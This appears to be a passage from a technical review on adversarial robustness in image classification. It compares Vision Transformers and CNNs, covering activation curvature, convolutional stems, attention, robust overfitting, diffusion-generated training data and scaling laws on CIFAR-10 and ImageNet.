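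Robust pre-training is not always the best starting point for very short fine-tuning. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) ranks combinations of model, pre-training and loss after five epochs of full fine-tuning. Among large models, a ViT-B with ordinary pre-training and standard adversarial training came first with 1,502 points, just ahead of a CLIP ConvNeXt-B trained with TRADES at 1,499. The best robustly pre-trained large model scored 1,474. But medium-sized CNNs with robust pre-training took the top three places overall, led by a ConvNeXt-T with 1,987 points.

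## Experiments on architecture: Vision Transformers, CNNs and their parts

Better recipes made adversarially trained ViTs much more robust, but some of the same changes also helped CNNs. To test whether attention itself adds robustness, researchers have adversarially trained ViTs and CNNs of similar size. On ImageNet, the best models of the two families differ by no more than about two percentage points in robust accuracy at the ℓ∞ budget used in training. ViTs often do better under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, which the training did not include, but attention is probably not the only reason.

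### ViTs and CNNs of similar size

Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S on ImageNet after 100 epochs of one-step adversarial training at ℓ∞ 4/255. The ResNet was much less robust at first. However, it used the ReLU activation function, while DeiT-S used GELU, a smooth function of similar shape. Switching the ResNet to GELU closed the gap:

| Model | Activation | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
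|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

ReLU has a kink at zero, so a small change to the image can change the gradient abruptly. Debenedetti and colleagues describe an earlier hypothesis that smooth activations make the inner maximisation easier, so that the network trains on stronger attacks. The ResNet and the ViT were still trained with different optimisers and augmentation, so the result shows that a ResNet can match a ViT's robustness, but not that the two architectures are equally robust under the same recipe.

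Mo and colleagues found that the ranking depended on the dataset. They trained Swin models with their ViT recipe and CNNs with default settings, then tested both with AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255:

| Model | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.5 million | 49.0% | 61.0% |
| Swin-Ti | 27.5 million | 44.0% | 71.8% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 66.9 million | 51.3% | 62.0% |
| Swin-S | 48.8 million | 44.9% | 73.8% |

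The CNNs led by five to six points on CIFAR-10, and Swin led by 11 to 12 points on Imagenette. Mo and colleagues suggest that Swin's design, which handles objects at several scales, helps little on 32 by 32 images. On the full ImageNet, their Swin-B scored 38.6% and a WideResNet from RobustBench scored 38.1%, but another group had trained the WideResNet.

Singh and colleagues made a closer comparison on ImageNet at 4/255, training ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, both with a convolutional stem, for 250 epochs on two-step attacks. The models had 89 and 87 million parameters and needed 16.0 and 17.9 billion operations per image. ConvNeXt-B reached 56.1% under AutoAttack and ViT-B 54.7%. With 5,000 test images and one training run per model, this gap is weak evidence that ConvNeXt is better. Singh and colleagues also list results from a concurrent study that used 300 epochs and three-step attacks, in which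 Swin-B scored 56.2% and ConvNeXt-B 55.8%.

*EasyRobust* (2025), which presents a robust training toolkit, concludes that adversarially trained ViTs have an advantage over CNNs. The choice of CNNs affects this conclusion. The weakest model in its comparison was VGG13, an early CNN, with 23.1% robust accuracy. Among models from an earlier release of the toolkit, a ResNet-101 scored 41.0% and a ViT-S half its size scored 39.2%.

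### Attacks with other norms

The difference between the families is larger for attacks that the models did not train on. Singh and colleagues tested models trained at ℓ∞ 4/255 with an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ1 budget of 75. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 image by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, so the ℓ2 attacker cannot do that. But the ℓ2 attacker can change 100 values by 0.2 each, about 13 times the ℓ∞ limit. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

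| Model | Trained by | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with GELU | Bai and colleagues | 35.5% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| DeiT-S | Bai and colleagues | 36.6% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

The ResNet and DeiT-S are almost equally robust to ℓ∞ attacks, but DeiT-S is far more robust to the other two. This advantage mostly disappears when the models are trained on ℓ2 attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and tested with AutoAttack at the same budget. DeiT-S scored 36.2% and a GELU ResNet-50 35.6%, while ConvNeXt-T scored highest at 41.4%.

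Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, tested 20 architectures on CIFAR-10. They trained all of them at ℓ∞ 8/255, with the same optimiser and augmentation, and attacked them with budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 1.5 for ℓ2 and 40 for ℓ1. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the model withstands every attack:

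| Model | Clean | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | PGD, ℓ1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | 76.0% | 38.2% | 35.8% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| ViT | 78.8% | 38.0% | 30.9% | 39.3% | 29.2% |
| MLP-Mixer | 62.9% | 31.8% | 29.3% | 36.5% | 27.4% |
| VGG | 84.3% | 41.7% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 25.3% |
| Swin | 80.4% | 41.3% | 26.6% | 30.5% | 25.0% |
| ResNet | 87.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 15.9% | 14.3% |
| CvT | 73.8% | 33.7% | 12.8% | 9.3% | 8.8% |

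PVTv2 is a Transformer that merges tokens as it goes deeper, and CvT is a Transformer that also uses convolutions. Liu and colleagues conclude that Transformers generalise better across attacks, while CNNs overfit to the ℓ∞ attack. The ranking only partly supports this, because CvT ranked last of all 20, and MLP-Mixer and VGG, which have no attention, both ranked above Swin.

Patch size had a large effect even within one architecture. Liu and colleagues retrained PVTv2 with smaller patches:

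| Patch width | Clean | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | PGD, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 76.0% | 38.2% | 35.8% | 46.1% |
| 2 pixels | 83.8% | 44.0% | 32.5% | 39.6% |
| 1 pixel | 87.5% | 46.6% | 23.5% | 24.8% |

With one-pixel patches, PVTv2 had nearly the same clean and ℓ∞ accuracy as the ResNet and lost much of its advantage under the other norms. Patch size may therefore explain some of the difference between ViTs and CNNs on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues suggest that small patches make a Transformer rely on local texture, as a CNN does.

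### The argument from weight sparsity

Liu and colleagues explain the Transformers' results by the sparsity of their weights, meaning that many weights are close to zero. They begin with a linear classifier that has d inputs and n training examples, and limit the ℓp norm of its weights to Θ. A standard measure of how easily a set of models can overfit is its Rademacher complexity, which depends on how well the models can fit random labels. Adversarial training adds a term to the upper bound on this complexity:

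$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\Theta\,d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

An ℓ∞ attack can lower a linear classifier's score by ε‖w‖₁, and the largest ‖w‖₁ that the limit allows is Θd^(1−1/p). The factor d^(1−1/p) is 1 for an ℓ1 limit (p = 1) and √d for an ℓ2 limit (p = 2), or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. An ℓ1 limit also tends to produce sparse weights. Liu and colleagues derive a similar bound for a simplified Transformer block and argue that attention layers make the weights sparser.

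They then measured the share of weights smaller than 1% of the largest weight in each trained network. This share was 65% for ViT and 63% for PVTv2, compared with 15% for ResNet and 11% for WideResNet. In CoAtNet, a hybrid of convolution and attention, the attention weights were the sparsest and the convolution weights the least sparse.

The correlation has exceptions. For example, VGG was less sparse than ResNet (12%) but 11 points more robust to the combined attacks. The theory also bounds the gap between training and test images under a single type of attack, but the Transformers' advantage appears when the type of attack changes.

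A more direct test is to make a CNN sparser. When Liu and colleagues added an ℓ1 penalty to ResNet's training, its accuracy under all attacks rose by about two points, far less than the 15-point gap to ViT. On ImageNet, 95% of ViT's weights and 92% of ResNet's counted as near zero, yet ViT still led, 24.8% to 20.1%. The accuracy gap shrank along with the difference in sparsity, as the theory predicts, but the dataset had changed too. Sparsity may contribute to robustness, but these results suggest it is not the main cause.

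### The convolutional stem

Singh and colleagues replaced ViT-S's patch stem with a convolutional stem like XCiT's, in which four layers of 3 by 3 filters each halve the image's width. A normalisation step and a GELU follow each layer. The new stem adds 3.3% to ViT-S's parameters and 8.1% to its computation. ConvNeXt's patches are 4 pixels wide, so its convolutional stem needs only two layers.

The table gives results on ImageNet for models trained at ℓ∞ 4/255. The small models trained for 300 epochs and ViT-B for 50. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack with the same three budgets as before:

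| Model | Stem | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Patch | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S | Convolutional | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Patch | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-B | Patch | 73.3% | 50.0% | 52.1% | 33.1% |
| ViT-B | Convolutional | 74.4% | 52.6% | 54.4% | 31.2% |

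On ViT-S, the convolutional stem raised robust accuracy by 4 points for ℓ∞, 13 for ℓ2 and almost 12 for ℓ1. The benefit was smaller on ViT-B, where ℓ1 robustness fell by 2 points. Most of the ViT-S models with the new stem also had 100 extra epochs of ordinary training before adversarial training began. The extra training cannot explain the whole effect, because the stem also helped when training started from random weights, raising ViT-S's robust accuracy from 31.8% to 34.4% for ℓ∞ and from 35.5% to 39.2% for ℓ2.

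One likely reason for the gains is easier optimisation. Tete Xiao and co-authors had found that a convolutional stem makes ordinary ViT training more stable and less sensitive to the choice of optimiser. The stem may also limit the effect of large changes to a few pixels. In a patch stem, each number in a token is a weighted sum of 768 pixel values, so a large change to one value passes straight into the token. A convolutional stem has several nonlinear steps that could learn to dampen it. Singh and colleagues leave open why the gains occur under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks.

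Overlapping filters in the stem are not enough on their own to improve robustness. On ConvNeXt-T, a single layer of overlapping 7 by 7 filters left ℓ2 robustness almost unchanged, at 38.4% compared with 38.1% for the patch stem, while two layers of 3 by 3 filters raised it to 47.8%. Small filters do not seem essential in a ViT, though. Two layers of 7 by 7 filters raised ViT-S's ℓ1 robustness from 16.5% to 32.3%, but raised its ℓ∞ robustness by only about one point.

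### Changing the attention

Zhang, Ding and colleagues point out that most comparisons of ViTs and CNNs measure performance without analysing the role of attention in adversarial training. A more direct test of attention's role is to replace it and keep the rest of the design. Isotropic ConvNeXt comes close to this. Like a ViT, it cuts the image into 16-pixel patches and passes them through identical blocks, but the blocks use convolutions instead of attention.

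Singh and colleagues trained Isotropic ConvNeXt-S and ViT-S for 300 epochs each, with both kinds of stem:

| Model | Stem | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patch | 44.2% | 36.6% | 14.9% |
| ViT-S | Patch | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 45.9% | 49.2% | 27.9% |
| ViT-S | Convolutional | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |

With a patch stem, the two models score within a point of each other under every norm. With a convolutional stem, the ViT scores about two points higher for ℓ∞ and one point higher for ℓ2, but one point lower for ℓ1. Attention therefore seems to matter less here than the stem does.

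Liu and colleagues varied the number of attention stages in CoAtNet on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under all attacks was 27.6% with convolutions in all four stages, 26.7% with one attention stage, 30.0% with two and 30.3% with three. More attention improved robustness overall, but clean accuracy fell from 79.1% with no attention stages to 74.3% with three.

Debenedetti and colleagues compared different kinds of attention. CaiT differs from DeiT mainly in adding the class token only in the last few layers, where it gathers information from the patches. XCiT compares features instead of patches. They trained all three on 100 ImageNet classes with the usual ViT recipe and tested them at ℓ∞ 4/255 with APGD on cross-entropy:

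| Model | Parameters | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 22 million | 62.5% | 33.3% |
| CaiT-S12 | 25 million | 70.2% | 35.8% |
| XCiT-S12 | 26 million | 85.1% | 54.8% |

XCiT's large lead has been credited to its attention, but XCiT also has a convolutional stem and small convolutions between neighbouring patches. The lead also depends on the dataset and recipe. On the full ImageNet, XCiT-S12 was less robust than DeiT-S with the usual recipe and more robust with the lighter one. An ordinary ViT-S with a convolutional stem and clean pre-training later beat XCiT-S12, so a model can do as well without XCiT's form of attention.

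Debenedetti and colleagues also looked for a reason why some architectures benefit more from adversarial training. They measured how close a k-step PGD attack comes to the loss of a 200-step attack:

$$d_k=\frac{L_k-L_{200}}{L_{200}}$$

If a one-step attack reaches a loss of 1.8 and the 200-step attack reaches 2.0, d₁ is −0.1. Values closer to zero mean that the short attacks used in training are nearly as strong as long ones. XCiT-S12 and ConvNeXt had values closer to zero than a GELU ResNet-50. ConvNeXt has no attention, so attention is not necessary for this property. The training recipe also mattered, because short attacks were very weak against an XCiT-S12 trained with heavy augmentation.

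*PatchGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in images, argues that attention is harder to attack when each token attends to many others. When tested on brain scans, a ViT-Base was less vulnerable on the groups of images where its last layer spread attention more widely. This is a correlation from a different task, and the groups could differ in other ways.

### Attention Random Dropping and Perturbation Random Masking

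Mo and colleagues used the structure of ViTs to develop two methods that change the training attack. Both weaken the attack early in training and then gradually restore it to full strength.

Attention Random Dropping (ARD) changes the gradient that the attack uses. The first half of a ViT block adds the attention output A(z) to its input z, so the gradient flows back along two paths, one through the attention and one directly. ARD switches off the attention path at random:

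$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{i-1}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_i'}\left(u_i\,\frac{\partial A_i}{\partial z_{i-1}}+1\right),\qquad u_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability } p\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here z′ᵢ is the sum of the attention output and the block's input, and fᵢ is the rest of block i. The forward pass does not change, so the model's predictions stay the same.

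Perturbation Random Masking (PRM) removes the perturbation δ from a random share k of the patches before each PGD step:

$$\delta'=M\odot\delta,\qquad \delta\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta'+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{\delta'}L(\theta,x+\delta',y))\big)$$

The mask M is 0 on the chosen patches and 1 elsewhere. Both p and k fall linearly from 1 to 0 over the first n_w epochs:

$$p=k=1-\frac{n}{n_w}$$

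where n is the current epoch. After that, training uses the ordinary PGD attack.

At the start of the schedule, both attacks are very weak. In a plain ViT, the patches affect the class token only through attention, so if p is 1, no gradient reaches the pixels and the attack amounts to random noise. With PRM at k = 1, every step restarts from the clean image, so the final perturbation is a single step of 2/255 instead of the full 8/255. At k = 0.5, a patch typically keeps about two steps' worth of changes. PRM therefore works much like ε warm-up, except that the strength varies from patch to patch.

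The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255. ConViT is a ViT whose attention initially favours nearby patches.

| Model | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, ARD and PRM | Imagenette, standard | Imagenette, ARD and PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 49.1% | 50.0% | 67.0% | 69.6% |
| DeiT-Ti | 43.6% | 46.0% | 53.8% | 63.0% |
| Swin-B | 46.9% | 47.5% | 74.6% | 76.2% |
| ConViT-B | 34.2% | 49.3% | 68.0% | 70.6% |

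The largest gains were on models that standard training had left with low clean accuracy, such as ConViT-B, which rose from 61.5% to 85.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. On the same dataset, models that already trained well gained about a point or less, and ARD alone lowered Swin-B's robust accuracy from 46.9% to 44.4%. Mo and colleagues chose the best of four values of n_w for each model and method, which slightly favours the new methods.

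A weaker attack early in training can help for much the same reason as clean pre-training. The model can first learn to classify the images, or adapt its pre-trained features to them, and then make those features robust. The main experiments do not compare ARD and PRM with plain ε warm-up, so they do not show whether acting on attention and patches matters.

### The curvature of the activation function

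Recent work has returned to the activation function, which made such a large difference to ResNet-50. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, studied how sharply it should bend. They measured this by the largest size of its second derivative, max|σ″|, and used functions whose curvature they could adjust. One of these was

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-\alpha x}},\qquad \max|\sigma''|=\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

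A small α makes the function almost linear, and a large α makes it almost identical to ReLU. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 peaked when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. This held for two ResNet architectures and three methods of adversarial training. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained with a method called DAJAT and tested with AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255:

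| Activation | Largest second derivative | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.5% | 48.1% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.9% | 51.7% |
| Adjustable function, α = 14 | 7 | 87.2% | 54.8% |
| ReLU | Infinite | 85.2% | 51.4% |

Yu and colleagues explain the peak by the shape of the loss as the weights change. For a network with one hidden layer and a squared loss, the second derivative of the loss with respect to a hidden unit's weight w is

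$$\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial w^2}=\big(v\,\sigma'(z)\,x\big)^2+(f-y)\,v\,\sigma''(z)\,x^2$$

where x is the input that w multiplies, z the hidden unit's total input, v its output weight, f the prediction and y the target. The second term grows with the activation's curvature and with the prediction error, which is often large in adversarial training. Too much curvature could therefore lead to sharp minima, which earlier research had linked to poorer robustness on new images. Too little makes the network nearly linear and limits what it can learn. In their experiments, a measure of sharpness was lowest in the same range of 4 to 10, but they measured it on ordinarily trained networks.

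GELU beat ReLU by only 0.3 points here, compared with nine points in the ImageNet experiment by Bai and colleagues. The datasets, networks and training attacks all differed, so the benefit of a smooth activation may depend on one or more of them. Yu and colleagues trained each setting once and tested no ViTs. Standard ViTs use GELU, whose curvature is well below the best range for ResNets, but these experiments don't show whether a sharper function would help a ViT.

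### Testing at a higher resolution

Singh and colleagues found that they could make a trained model more robust simply by giving it larger images. All their models trained at 224 by 224 pixels. At 256 by 256, an image has 31% more values, and an ℓ∞ attacker can change each of them by the full 4/255. This should make the attack stronger, yet robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose:

| Model | Best test resolution | Robust at 224 | Robust at best resolution |
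|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, patch stem | 256 | 44.0% | 44.2% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 288 | 48.1% | 49.3% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 256 | 54.7% | 55.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 256 | 56.1% | 57.3% |

Clean accuracy also improved at these resolutions, probably because larger images show more detail. This gain outweighs the attacker's extra freedom at moderate budgets, but does not always do so at larger ones. For example, ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 30.4% to 31.0% at 256 pixels but fell to 27.9% at 320.

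A ViT needs a small adjustment to process larger images. At 256 pixels it has a 16 by 16 grid of patches instead of 14 by 14, so Singh and colleagues interpolated the position embeddings to fit. They also found that models with a convolutional stem lost less accuracy at very high resolutions than those with a patch stem.

### What matching size and compute leaves uncontrolled

Two models with the same number of parameters and operations can still differ in their activation function, stem, patch size and starting weights. Changing only the activation function changed ResNet-50's score by nine points, six times the final gap between ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B.

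Using the same recipe for both models can still bias the comparison, because the recipe may suit one of them better. Liu and colleagues trained every architecture with AdamW, which made ResNet-50's adversarial training collapse in experiments by Bai and colleagues. Singh and colleagues based their heavy augmentation on ConvNeXt's ordinary training recipe and used the same weight decay. Tuning each model separately would avoid this bias, but the result would then depend on how much effort went into each.

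The same number of attack steps can also produce attacks of different strength, as the measurements of d_k show. With patch stems, ConvNeXt-T led ViT-S by 7.3 points for ℓ∞ after 50 epochs with heavy augmentation, and by 4.6 points after 300 epochs. A short comparison can therefore understate what a ViT would achieve with more training. ViTs may also gain more than CNNs from additional data.

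## Experiments with larger models and more data

Most of the models in the architecture comparisons had fewer than 100 million parameters and were trained only on the standard datasets. Larger models and more training images have since raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack to almost 75% on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 and to 71% on ImageNet at 4/255. The two changes work better together than alone, because a large model overfits when data is limited and a small model cannot make full use of the extra images.

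### Network capacity

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues tested how large a network has to be for PGD training to work. They started with a CNN for MNIST that had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 hidden units, and repeatedly doubled its size. With ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, small networks trained with PGD gave every image the same label, which is right for about one digit in ten, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

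A robust classifier has to separate the boxes around the training images, where each box contains every image within the perturbation budget. This usually requires a more complicated boundary than an ordinary classifier needs to separate the images themselves, and a small network may be unable to form it.

The loss then favours a network that ignores the image over one that is accurate only on clean images. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3 on every image, whatever the attack does. If a network is accurate on clean images but an attack can push the probability of the correct digit down to 0.01, its loss under attack is 4.6.

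On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss on PGD examples fell as the networks grew. Larger networks also withstood one-step attacks better when trained without adversarial examples.

### Robust overfitting

Long training rarely harms test accuracy in ordinary deep learning. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust test accuracy fell late in adversarial training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing. They named this effect robust overfitting and observed it on all four datasets they tested.

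The table gives robust accuracy under PGD (ten steps on CIFAR-10). The final figure is the average over the last five epochs. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked shortly after the first learning rate drop at epoch 100. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Budget | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
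| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the best checkpoint instead of the last one. It brought standard PGD training to 56.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as the 56.6% reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Much of the apparent progress since 2017 had therefore come from early stopping. Rice and colleagues chose the best checkpoint on the test set, which makes the peak accuracies slightly optimistic. Choosing it on held-out training images avoids this problem.

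Rice and colleagues also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on large weights, and augmentation with MixUp and Cutout, which blanks out part of each image. None did better than early stopping, and changing the size of the network did not prevent overfitting either. Only training on extra unlabelled images beat early stopping alone, and only at some checkpoints, because accuracy varied widely from epoch to epoch. This fits the theoretical result that robustness can require many more examples than clean accuracy does.

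### Generated training images

The first large gains from extra data came from real photographs. A CIFAR-10 model from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255, according to an older RobustBench table reproduced on Nicholas Carlini's page *Initial Query*. The model, a WideResNet-28-10, has 28 layers, each ten times the standard width.

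Researchers later replaced the extra photographs with images from diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, so it can create a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a newer diffusion model called EDM. With ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, their models reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, beating earlier work that had used extra photographs.

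The diffusion model had learned only from the dataset's own 50,000 training images, so no outside photographs influenced the classifier, even indirectly. The diffusion model supplied millions of plausible variations, which are harder to memorise than a fixed set of 50,000 images.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, isolated the effect of these images. They trained the same ViT on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs each time and changed only the share of generated images. Robust accuracy is under 40-step PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255:

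| Share of generated images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

With the model and training length fixed, generated images added almost 17 points. Some of this gain came from avoiding robust overfitting, since Wu and colleagues always tested the last checkpoint. A model trained only on generated images did almost as well as one trained on the best mixture of real and generated images.

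The number of generated images also affects how long training remains useful. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, compiled results for WideResNets on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Model | Generated images | Epochs | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 200 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
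| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 800 | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.4% | 67.3% |

With 1 million images, doubling the training length added only 0.6 points. Using 20 million images and then tripling that doubled length added another 3.4 points, but these runs do not show how much of that gain came from the extra images alone.

Image quality seems to matter as well as quantity. Sven Gowal and co-authors trained a WideResNet-70-16 for 2,000 epochs with 100 million images from a diffusion model older than EDM and reached 66.1%. Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 70.7% with the same architecture, number of epochs and batch size, but only 50 million images from EDM. However, Huang and colleagues suggest that image quality may not be the main reason generated data helps, because generated images also tend to be easier to classify than real ones.

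They also used the diffusion model while training the classifier on attacked images, adding a loss term that pulls the classifier's internal features for each attacked image towards those the diffusion model computes for the original. This raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points when the classifier trained only on real images, but by only 0.7 points with 1 million generated images and 0.6 with 20 million. The smaller gains suggest that the features and the generated images provide partly overlapping information.

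### Scaling laws on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how model size, dataset size and image quality together affect robustness. They ran 238 training runs on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ perturbation bound of 8/255, using TRADES with ten-step attacks. To fit their scaling laws, they used eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters and datasets of 5 to 100 million generated images. They trained on almost every image only once.

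They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and zero means the statistics match. Their seven sets of images had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54.

Their main formula predicts the test loss from the number of parameters N, the number of training images D and the FID q:

$$L(N,D,q)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+q)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+q)^{\epsilon}$$

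The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third term is a floor that depends on neither model size nor dataset size. The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28, where ε is a fitted exponent, not the perturbation budget. Because α and β are small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images.

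Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line that converts loss to robust accuracy, 1.2575 − 0.7496L. Combining the two formulas separates the predicted effects. The accuracies below are for 40-step PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss, which gives results about one point higher than AutoAttack:

| Setting | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 million parameters, 100 million images, FID 1.65 | 69.5% |
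| Ten times the parameters | 72.1% |
| Ten times the images | 72.9% |
| FID of zero | 73.0% |
| All three changes | 80.0% |
| Unlimited parameters and images, FID 1.65 | 83.7% |
| Unlimited parameters and images, FID of zero | 89.8% |

Training a model with N parameters on D images takes about 7,822·N·D arithmetic operations, so using ten times as many parameters increases compute as much as using ten times as many images. With good images, it is best to increase both at about the same rate. A hundredfold increase in compute is then enough for a model and a dataset that are each roughly ten times as large.

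By this standard, the WideResNet-70-16 from Wang, Pang and colleagues was too large for its training budget. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller network (79 million parameters instead of 267 million) on more images. The smaller network reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.9 points higher than the larger one. This is a good test of the law because they chose the settings from its predictions before training the network.

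Their best model was a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters. It processed 500 million images, drawn from 300 million different generated images and CIFAR-10 itself. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack.

The law also predicts that more compute alone will not bring models to human accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated from a small trial that people classify about 90% of the attacked images correctly. Even with unlimited perfect images, a model would need about 10³⁰ operations to match this, about 700 million times the compute of their best model. That would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs.

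This forecast extends the curve far beyond the measurements, so it depends heavily on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three formulas. For a budget of 10²⁵ operations and images with an FID of 1.76, the two with a floor on the loss predict losses of 0.61 and 0.63, or robust accuracies of about 80% and 79%. The one without a floor predicts a loss of 0.50, or a robust accuracy of about 88%. The forecast also assumes WideResNets and the same training method. A better architecture or algorithm could follow a different curve, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will require a better architecture or algorithm.

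### Vision Transformers against WideResNets

WideResNets had led the CIFAR leaderboards for years, and in the experiments by Mo and colleagues, Swin models trailed CNNs by five to six points on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues suspected that ViTs lacked data, so they trained ViTs with ten-step TRADES on a mix of real images and the 50 million EDM images that Wang, Pang and colleagues had released. Their ViTs used patches of 2 by 2 pixels, so a 32 by 32 image became 256 tokens.

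The results on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255, were:

| Model | Parameters | Epochs | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.94% |

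At 2,000 epochs, the larger ViT was only 0.9 points more robust than the smaller one. Training the smaller model three times as long added 1.2 points, and training the larger one five times as long added 2.8. The longer runs reused the same generated images, so extra training can help without new data when the dataset is already large.

The evidence that ViTs are better than WideResNets at equal training length is weaker. ViT-B/2 led by 0.6 points after Wu and colleagues tuned the TRADES weight and label smoothing (which replaces hard labels with slightly softer ones). With the WideResNet's values for both settings, ViT-B/2 scored 71.07% and led by only 0.4 points. On 10,000 test images, a lead of this size could be due to chance. But ViT-B/2 had less than a third as many parameters and needed 21.9 billion operations per image, compared with the WideResNet's 38.8 billion.

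A comparison with the best model from Bartoldson and colleagues, a WideResNet, provides better evidence for ViTs. That model and the longest-trained ViT-L/2 each processed about 500 million training images. The WideResNet had more parameters and trained on six times as many different generated images, of slightly better quality, but the ViT was 1.2 points more robust. The two groups used different optimisers and TRADES weights, so the architecture may not account for the whole difference.

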